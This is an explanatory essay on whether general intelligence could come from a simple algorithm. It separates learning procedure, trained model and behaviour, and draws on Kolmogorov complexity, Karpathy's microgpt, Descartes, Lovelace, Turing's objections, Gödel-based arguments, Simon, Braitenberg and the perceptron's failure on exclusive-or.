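# The intuition that intelligence must be complicated, and the resistance to simple algorithms as its source

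## What a simple algorithm for intelligence would be

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out, such as the school method for long division. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, usually judged against human ability. For as long as there have been computers, people have argued about whether an algorithm could give a machine general intelligence, and how complicated that algorithm would have to be. Some researchers expect a short, general method of learning from experience to be enough, given sufficient data and computing power. Others expect a thinking machine to need many separate mechanisms, and some philosophers deny that any algorithm could think.

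*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* is the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook by the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen. He counts a computer as intelligent if its capabilities match or exceed human thinking. He has no serious doubt that such a computer is possible, but asks whether a simple algorithm would be enough. Many people, he writes, have a strong sense that intelligence has "considerable irreducible complexity". They are so impressed by the variety and flexibility of human thought that they rule out a simple algorithm.

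Nielsen thinks people rule out a simple algorithm for intelligence too early. A sixteenth-century observer saw stars that moved regularly and comets that appeared and vanished unpredictably, and had little reason to expect one set of principles to explain both. A century later, Newton's theory of gravitation explained both, along with the tides. Nielsen also cites the periodic table and natural selection. These examples show that something can look hopelessly complicated and still have a simple explanation, but not how often this happens, since nobody keeps a list of the phenomena that looked complicated and were.

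He admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things and so discover more. But he doubts that anyone will ever find a really short program, "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code", or an easily described neural network that implements artificial intelligence. That doubt is harder to test than it looks, because "a program that implements artificial intelligence" could mean either the program that does the learning or the system that the learning produces.

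### Procedure, model and behaviour

When a programmer writes a tax calculator, the code she writes does the task. In machine learning, she writes a learning procedure, a program that adjusts a model from data or experience. The trained model is the network with its final weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it does the task after learning has ended. An onlooker sees the model's behaviour, which is distinct from both the learning procedure and the trained model.

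The learning procedure, the trained model and the model's behaviour are all easy to see in a very small example. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line Python file that trains a language model on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones. The 200 lines include the learning procedure, the trained model consists of 4,192 numbers, and it produces plausible names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

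With these apart, the intuition that intelligence must be complicated turns out to cover three different claims:

- (a) The learning procedure must be complicated. No short training program will yield general intelligence, however much data and computation it consumes. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020, described this as a common belief that drives much research, and set against it the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple learning procedures are enough at sufficient scale.
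- (b) The finished mind must be complicated. Whatever does the thinking has to contain a great deal of machinery, wherever the machinery came from.
- (c) No procedure of any kind could think. On this view the length of the program is beside the point. Nielsen declines to argue with it and expects its defenders to look one day like the vitalists, who held that living things contain a special force beyond physics and chemistry.

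Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. A simple learning procedure may well produce a complicated mind, as most believers in the scaling hypothesis expect. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence that the mind is complicated as evidence against a simple learning procedure.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in his "Society of Mind" theory that intelligence comes from a large number of simple but very different processes working together. "The trick is that there is no trick", he wrote, and he later pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with different structures and jobs. This is good evidence that the finished mind is complicated, but it implies a complicated learning procedure only if different structures must have different origins. Nielsen replies that nobody has argued convincingly for that assumption. The regions might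 all grow out of common principles, just as gravity explains the paths of both comets and planets. His estimate that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections also supports this possibility.

### Three measures of simplicity

An algorithm can be called simple because its program is short, because it has little built-in knowledge, or because it uses little data and computation. Built-in knowledge means the facts, rules or structure about a task that people put into a system before it learns.

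The measures often conflict, so a system can usually be called simple or complicated depending on which one is used. A chess program that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game is a few dozen lines long and contains no knowledge beyond the rules, but no computer could ever finish running it. A program that looks up questions in a table of prepared answers is even shorter and runs instantly, but someone had to put all its knowledge into the table.

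Program length has an exact mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of symbols, p is a program, and U is the computer or programming language that runs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A million digits generated by rolling a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves, which take about 3.3 million bits.

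The digits of pi look like the die throws. Each digit turns up about a tenth of the time, and no known statistical pattern helps anyone to guess the next one. Yet John Machin found in 1706 that

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), where arctan(x) = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …

Three terms of the first series and one of the second already give 3.1416. A program of perhaps a dozen lines can extend the sum to any length, and changing one number in it takes the output from a million digits to a billion. A person who received the digits without the formula would have no way to tell that such a short program could produce them, and would probably judge them as complex as the die throws.

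Unlike the digits of pi, most strings are as complicated as they look. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description that saves more than k bits. For a saving of more than ten bits, that is under one in a thousand. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute K for every string. Finding a short program puts an upper bound on the complexity of its output, but failing to find one proves very little. Someone could therefore show that intelligence has a short learning procedure by writing it down, but if no such procedure exists, that may never be proved.

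A trained model also differs from pi in that its weights come from training data as well as a learning procedure. Their Kolmogorov complexity can therefore be no greater than the length of the program plus the length of the data, give or take a small constant. (Training usually starts from random numbers, but Karpathy's code fixes the seed that generates them, so the same file and the same names should give the same 4,192 weights.) This means a short program can produce a very complicated model, provided the data supply the complexity.

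### How next-word training works

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, learned by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. More precisely, language models predict tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. In Karpathy's miniature version, each token is a single letter or a marker for the start or end of a name. The training procedure repeats three steps.

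1. Predict. The program feeds a stretch of text into the network. The network combines it with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and puts out a probability for every possible next token.
2. Score. The program looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability p that the network gave it. In bits, the penalty is −log₂ p.
3. Adjust. The program changes every weight slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

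Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gave 0.25, the penalty is 2 bits, because 0.25 is one half times one half. A probability of 1 brings no penalty, while a probability of one in 1,024 brings a penalty of 10 bits, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. The network only has to put more probability on what people actually wrote, and this training applies no separate standard of grammar or truth.

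The adjustment goes by the name of gradient descent. For each weight w the program works out the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L rises as w rises, and then takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Karpathy illustrates gradients with a toy formula, L = a × b + a. With a = 2 and b = 3, L is 8. The gradient for a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The gradient for b is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves a to 1.96 and b to 2.98, and L falls from 8 to about 7.8. A language model has a far longer formula with far more weights, but the calculus is the same. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights in one pass, working backwards through the formula from the loss and multiplying rates of change along the way. Most training programs, including microgpt,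 use a refinement called Adam, which smooths each weight's gradient over recent steps and adapts the size of its step.

Microgpt takes 1,000 such steps, one name at a time, in about a minute on a laptop. Its loss starts at about 4.8 bits per letter, equivalent to guessing at random among 27 symbols, and ends around 3.4 bits, roughly equivalent to guessing among 11. By then the weights reflect regularities that Karpathy didn't program in, such as "q" and "u" appearing together and names rarely having three consonants in a row. The same code can learn the patterns in city names or short poems if it is given a file of those instead.

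So the built-in knowledge is small but not zero. The network's design, a simplified version of GPT-2's transformer, assumes that the data form a sequence, that order matters, and that earlier tokens are relevant to later ones. Researchers took a long time to arrive at that design, and a line count doesn't measure that work.

### Two hundred lines and 175 billion weights

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in 96 layers, or 875 million weights for each of microgpt's 200 lines of code. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 with Karpathy's script, so this comparison relies on his judgement that the many changes between the script and a commercial model leave the core algorithm the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives that judgement some support. It describes its approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the method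 behind GPT-2 and reports on eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million weights. The settings listed for the smallest and largest models differ in a handful of values, such as the number of layers, the width of each layer and the learning rate. Changing those values makes the trained model 1,400 times larger without making the description of the method any longer.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a working program is only an upper limit on the length needed, since someone may find a shorter version. *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a walk-through of the code, quotes Karpathy on an earlier version that took 243 lines, before he found a simpler way to write the part that computes gradients.

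More importantly, a line count leaves out the libraries a program depends on. Karpathy's earlier project *minGPT* defines a GPT in about 300 lines, but it relies on PyTorch, a large software library, to compute the gradients. Microgpt computes its own gradients but still needs Python. In October 2025 Karpathy released *nanochat*, a fuller program that builds a small chatbot from start to finish. It has 8,304 lines in 44 files, plus a 2,004-line file that lists the outside packages it depends on. Willison (2025) reported that about $100 of rented computing time is enough to train a *nanochat* model with 561 million weights that can just about hold a conversation.

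Microgpt trains on a ready-made list of names, whereas Karpathy notes that commercial models train on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, from which engineers have removed duplicates and low-quality text and which they have mixed in careful proportions. To turn the result into a chatbot, developers train it further on conversations that people have selected, and then on its own answers, which people or other programs have scored. These steps don't lengthen the core algorithm, but they add a good deal of human judgement to the system, and people wrote most of the text in the first place. A sceptic can fairly object that the program is short because the knowledge is in the training data.

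The last omission is the engineering of the computer cluster. Karpathy's code opens with the comment that "Everything else is just efficiency", which is true of the algorithm but understates the importance of efficiency. Gwern puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A rough estimate from microgpt's one-minute run is that it performs a few million useful operations a second. At that rate, GPT-3's training would take billions of years. Making the training affordable for a company means splitting the work across thousands of processors for months and storing numbers at reduced precision without letting the errors build up. It also means running many smaller trials to choose the settings, since a wrong choice at full scale can waste millions of dollars.

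Whether Nielsen's doubt about a thousand lines still holds therefore depends on what is counted. Microgpt is about a fifth of that length, but it generates first names, and nobody would call it intelligent. The core of a large model's training method would probably fit within a thousand lines too, but the libraries and cluster software would not. GPT-3's weights, printed one per line, would take 175 billion lines.

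## Philosophical arguments about machines, complexity and human uniqueness

### Descartes and the universal instrument

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes considered how many parts a thinking machine would need. He thought that animals were machines and that the human body was one too, capable of sleep, memory and even imagination without a soul. Craftsmen had already built moving figures from very few pieces compared with the bones, muscles and nerves of an animal, and he argued that nobody could tell a mechanical ape with the right organs from a real one. He thought a mechanical human, however, could be told from a real one in two ways.

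Descartes argued that a machine might utter words, or cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, however well it did others. Reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, he wrote, whereas a machine's organs need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". He called it "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. In the language of his time, this meant impossible for practical purposes, though not self-contradictory.

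Descartes's reasoning holds for a machine that stores a separate reply to every possible remark. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible strings of twenty words, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still be far too many to store. Descartes wrongly assumed that every machine has to work this way. Long division, for example, is a short set of steps that gives the right answer even for numbers nobody has divided before.

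Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains that a digital computer with enough storage and time can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states by fixed rules. Because of this universality, a new task needs a new program but no new parts. Descartes had argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each situation, and a computer might still need as many separate programs. Universality doesn't settle whether a short program could cover every situation.

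Descartes's argument about parts is an early form of claim (b), that whatever does the thinking must contain a great deal of machinery. He also held that the rational soul could not come from matter and that God must create it separately. This amounts to claim (c), that no procedure of any kind could think. The argument about parts gives claim (c) only weak support, since it shows at most that a thinking machine would be too big to build.

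### What Lovelace's engine could originate

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, in the 1830s but never finished building it. The classic account is *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea. Ada Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added long notes. Menabrea divided mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. In her last note, Lovelace placed the engine on the mechanical side, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to prevent exaggerated hopes, though she also expected people to undervalue the engine once those hopes collapsed.

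Lovelace clearly meant that the programmer must know the steps in advance, not the answer, though her remark could be read either way. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout mathematics. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute as many of them as anyone wants.

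On this reading, Lovelace's remark is true but is a weak objection to the idea of a thinking machine. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew, without proving that no machine could learn. He added that the Analytical Engine was itself universal, so if any digital machine can learn, the engine could have learned too, given enough storage and speed.

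Other people had turned Ada Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He blamed the claim on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows all its consequences, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but people are still working out their consequences.

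Lovelace's remark supports claim (a), that the learning procedure must be complicated, only if the programmer has to specify intelligent behaviour in detail. Karpathy did not have to do this in *microgpt*, because he specified only how the machine should learn.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said Turing meant it more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Much of the paper consists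 of replies to nine objections. Two appeal to the soul or to human superiority, six (including Lovelace's) name something machines supposedly cannot do, and one comes from mathematical logic.

According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this and replied that it limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. This objection is the plainest form of claim (c), and no discovery about algorithms could confirm or refute it.

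The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought it called for consolation rather than refutation. He suspected that the feeling behind it also made the theological argument popular. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. This is a guess about why people hold a belief, and it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Psychologists have since run experiments on human exceptionalism, the belief that certain abilities set humans apart from animals and machines.

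Of the things machines supposedly cannot do, Turing treated consciousness most carefully. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, if this standard were taken strictly, Jefferson could not know that any other person thinks. He imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its choice of words, explaining for instance that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He thought Jefferson would hesitate to dismiss such answers as an easy trick. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered. Even if Jefferson was right, a machine that felt nothing might still have every human ability, and such a machine would count as generally intelligent.

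Other critics told Turing that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or learn from experience. They usually gave no reasons, and Turing suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for anything slightly different. He argued that many of these limits came from the machines' tiny storage, which until recently had rarely reached even a thousand digits. He thus concedes something to claim (b), since his explanation implies that a machine must hold a lot of information to behave in varied ways.

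Turing also wrote that people were unimpressed when he explained how a machine could do one of the things on the list. They felt that the method, being mechanical, must be "rather base". They were now objecting to how machines do things, rather than to what machines can do. Showing that a simple method works can't answer this objection, because people will dismiss any success once it is explained. Turing's only evidence that people reason this way was his own experience.

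Another objection is that the nervous system is continuous. A small error in the size of an incoming nerve impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one, so a digital machine can't copy it exactly. Turing answered that a digital computer only has to give the right sort of answer, which is much easier than predicting a continuous machine's exact output. His example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. Asked for the value of π, it might type a slightly inaccurate figure that no digital computer could predict. But a digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

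The objection from informality is that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. A driver who knows what red and green lights mean may still meet a broken signal that shows both. Turing agreed that nobody could write such a rulebook, but he argued that people might still obey laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that govern their bodies whether or not they know them. He could think of no circumstances in which scientists could say they had searched enough to rule such laws out. To show how hard a rule can be to find, he described a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict a new one. Output can look complicated even when the program that produces it is short, as with the digits of pi.

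The last ability that machines supposedly lacked was telepathy. Turing thought the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming" and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room. Later experimenters could not reproduce the results reliably, and the objection has disappeared from the debate.

### The child machine

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, but he did estimate how much work it would take to program a machine to play the imitation game. He put the storage capacity of the brain between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the game, about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, so he thought they might finish the job if none of their work was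 thrown away.

Turing preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped it had so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. This clearly separates claims (a) and (b). The adult mind would still hold about a billion digits, but most of them would come from its education.

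The simplest form of teaching uses rewards, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments, which make it less likely to. Turing saw that this conveys very little information, at most one bit per signal. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Next-word training avoids the limit differently, because the identity of the next token usually gives the network more information than a yes or no would.

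Turing thought opinions could reasonably differ on how complex the child machine should be. An experimenter might make it as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference. Turing expected to try many designs, in a process similar to evolution. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

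Turing also used the plan to answer people who thought a rule-bound machine could not learn. He explained that the rules governing learning stay fixed and determine how other rules, of "only an ephemeral validity", change. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern network, the weights take the place of the changing rules. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, as people who train language models are today.

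Turing had little evidence in 1950 that his idea of a child machine would work. He had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. His guess that the newborn brain is like a mostly blank notebook could also be wrong, since evolution may have built in a good deal before birth. That would remove his main reason for expecting a simple child program to work, though a machine need not learn the way a child does.

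### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Unlike the other objections, the mathematical objection starts from a proof. Turing had shown that any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some questions about machines wrongly or not at all. Critics inferred that the human mind, which supposedly has no such gap, can't be a machine. Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of similar limits.

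Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave the objection its best-known form, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It goes like this:

1. A machine that turns out truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system S. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms of S, and its operations are the rules of inference.
2. For any such system, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G is not provable in S".
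3. If S proved G, it would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, G is not provable in S. That is exactly what G asserts, so G is true.
4. The machine can therefore never produce G, but a person who follows the reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person is not that machine. Since the argument works against any machine that anyone proposes, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

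Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind. The program's length doesn't matter either, and Lucas wrote that the procedure works "however complicated a machine we construct". His argument therefore supports claim (c) but not (a) or (b).

The main reply concerns step 4. A person can see only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If a person were such a system, she couldn't prove her own consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas in conversation before the paper came out.

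Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, and withdraw one of the statements when they notice. He thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out, however, that people may have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and still be inconsistent. Lucas also does not show why a machine could not rely on informal grounds.

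The philosopher Paul Benacerraf found another gap in 1967. Constructing G requires a full understanding of S. If the system behind human thought is too complicated for anyone to understand, people could be machines and never find their own Gödel sentence. So if claim (b) is true, it undermines the main argument for claim (c). Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence.

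Whiteley (1962), in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reformulated it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose, he argued, that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But by supposition my reasoning is no more than F′, which can't prove that sentence, so the supposition must be false. The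 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. Penrose answered that only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true has to be sound, but McDermott found that notion too vague.

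Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. The theorem alone doesn't establish which is true. It also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and a learning machine may contradict itself. Turing expected human fallibility to appear naturally in any machine that learned, and today's language models do contradict themselves.

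At the end of his paper, Lucas conceded that a machine above a certain level of complexity might begin to have a mind of its own. He was drawing on Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles, in which little happens below a critical size and a chain reaction starts above it. "But then it would cease to be a machine", Lucas wrote, because nobody could explain what it did from the working of its parts. On this view, engineers might build a mind out of "very, very complicated systems" of valves and relays, but it wouldn't count as a machine. Anyone who wants to know whether artificial intelligence is possible can accept that restriction on the word "machine". Lucas's claim is also now about complexity, and Gödel's theorem provides no evidence for it.

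### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith tried to derive claim (c) directly from the complexity of the brain. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the nervous system, including the brain, and that a computer can only run what somebody can express as a mathematical model. They also argue that no mathematical model can capture a complex system well enough to reproduce what it does, and they conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

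Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on their claim about models. In what they call a complex system, the parts change the way they interact over time, energy keeps flowing through the whole, and the same input can have different effects in different contexts. Tiny differences in the starting state can grow until prediction becomes impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning cannot solve this problem, because it needs a representative sample and the system keeps changing, so its past behaviour does not represent its future behaviour.

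William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they had shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, which doesn't rule out new kinds of theory. He also doubted that an intelligent machine would need a perfect model of the brain.

Rapaport's second point is more damaging, and Turing's differential analyser shows why. Predicting exactly what a particular system will do next is far harder than producing the same kind of behaviour. A good weather model can generate a year of realistic weather, though no model can predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next year. An intelligent machine has to respond sensibly, but it doesn't have to say what Barry Smith would have said. Next-word training is not designed to model neurons.

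The worry about samples is more serious, because a model trained on the past may well fail when the world changes. Testing can show how badly it fails. The book came out a few months before ChatGPT and included a chapter on why machines would not master human language. If mastery means what a user can observe in a conversation, that forecast now looks wrong. If it means something behind the conversation, the argument is now the same as Jefferson's. Landgrebe and Smith make a good case for claim (b), but to get from there to claim (c) they have to assume that a thinking machine must copy the brain.

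### Complicated effects and simple causes

Many of these arguments draw on the more general principle that a complicated effect needs a cause at least as complicated. This principle fits everyday experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that nobody ever sees a spear making a spear-maker or a pot making a potter.

Robert MacKenzie Beverley relied on the principle when he attacked Darwin in 1868. He complained that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He accused Darwin of a "strange inversion of reasoning" for putting "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator. Dennett quoted the passage in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and thought it an excellent summary of the theory, wrong only in its indignation. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Repeated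 for long enough, this process produces eyes and wings without anyone understanding how to make them.

In a 2009 article named after Beverley's phrase, Dennett found the same inversion in Turing's work. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living and had to understand arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the sums without knowing what arithmetic was, which Dennett calls "competence without comprehension".

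Natural selection refutes the principle as a universal law. It also bears directly on claim (a), since its rule is short and it eventually produced human intelligence. But that took billions of years and a whole planet, so it doesn't show that a short procedure would succeed with the data and computing power available to people.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that the complexity of behaviour can come mostly from the environment. His example was an ant walking home across a beach. Its track is full of turns and detours that would be hard to describe, but the ant has only a rough sense of where home lies and turns aside when it meets an obstacle. Most of the track's complexity comes from the beach. The ant's rule, the beach and the starting point together limit the track's Kolmogorov complexity, just as the program and the data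 limit that of a trained model.

Simon suggested that people are like the ant. One of his examples was the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, but people don't search through them. They see that 5 + 5 makes T equal to 0 and carries 1, so R, the last digit of L + L + 1 in the next column, must be odd. The structure of the puzzle guides each step, and Simon thought that a few simple mechanisms and a small short-term memory could account for much of what people did.

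But to extend this to an expert, Simon had to count the contents of her long-term memory as part of the environment. He estimated that a chess master remembers something like 50,000 familiar patterns. If those patterns are part of the master's mind, her mind is complicated, and claim (b) stands. Simon's argument is about where the complexity came from, so it counts mainly against claim (a). Real ants are also less simple than Simon's. Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues found that desert ants keep a running record of the directions and distances they have walked, which lets them head straight home after a winding search.

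In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the case more exactly with a series of imaginary machines, small carts with light sensors wired to their motors. One cart has a sensor at each front corner and a motor on each rear wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the cart and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. Each sensor drives the opposite wheel, and each unit of light adds one centimetre per second to that wheel's speed, so the right wheel runs at 6 and the left wheel at 4. The cart moves forward at the average, 5 centimetres per second. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, it turns left at (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees. Once it faces the lamp, the two readings are equal and it drives straight. Both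 readings rise as it gets closer, so it speeds up until it hits the lamp.

With the wires uncrossed, the left wheel runs at 6 and the right at 4, so the cart turns away from the lamp and slows as the light fades. If light instead slows the wheels, so that each runs at 10 minus the reading of the sensor on its own side, the left wheel runs at 4 and the right at 6. The cart then turns towards the lamp and slows as it approaches, stopping when both readings reach 10. Braitenberg remarked that an observer would call the first cart aggressive, the second a coward, and the third a lover of lamps. The carts differ only in where two wires go and whether light speeds up the wheels or slows them down.

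Braitenberg called his general lesson the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". It is easy to build a simple mechanism and watch what it does, but hard to work out the mechanism from its behaviour alone. As a result, he wrote, "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity". His carts illustrate how people could make this mistake, but because they are a thought experiment, they aren't evidence of how often people make it.

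The carts are a long way from general intelligence. The three described here have no memory, don't learn, and respond to every lamp in the same way. Braitenberg had to add thresholds, memory and prediction as he worked towards his fourteenth vehicle. For one of the intermediate models, he replaced design with a process in which the builder copies carts that have stayed on a table, makes occasional copying mistakes, and leaves the carts that fall off on the floor. The survivors may work well for reasons the builder doesn't understand. This process puts into practice the idea that Beverley considered absurd, but it also doesn't show how many carts would have to fall before one could answer a question.

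## What AI researchers wrote, forecast and told surveys

AI researchers have to judge how complicated intelligence is before they can decide what to build. Their papers, forecasts and survey answers record what they expected, and often why. Their first big public dispute was about a machine with a very short learning procedure.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, which the US Navy had funded, to reporters. A simulation on an IBM computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt suggested that perceptrons might explore other planets.

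He had much better grounds for a narrower claim about learning. The part of a perceptron that learns is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires (outputs 1) if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the learning procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on and lowers the threshold. If it fires when it shouldn't, the procedure does the reverse.

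Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire if either of them is on. Both weights and θ start at 0, and each correction changes them by 1. For the inputs (1, 0) the sum is 0, which isn't greater than θ, so the unit doesn't fire. The correction makes w₁ = 1 and θ = −1. Now the unit fires even when both inputs are off, and correcting that mistake returns θ to 0. Two similar corrections, starting from the inputs (0, 1), make w₂ = 1 and leave θ at 0. The unit then gets all four cases right.

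Rosenblatt and others proved that this procedure always succeeds after a finite number of corrections, provided that some setting of the weights and threshold gives the right answer for every example. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT investigated that proviso in *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest case that fails it is exclusive-or, where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The four cases require:

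- both inputs off, so the unit stays silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only input 1 on, so the unit fires: w₁ > θ
- only input 2 on, so the unit fires: w₂ > θ
- both inputs on, so the unit stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the inequalities for the two cases in which the unit fires gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. But when both inputs are on, w₁ + w₂ must be at most θ. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

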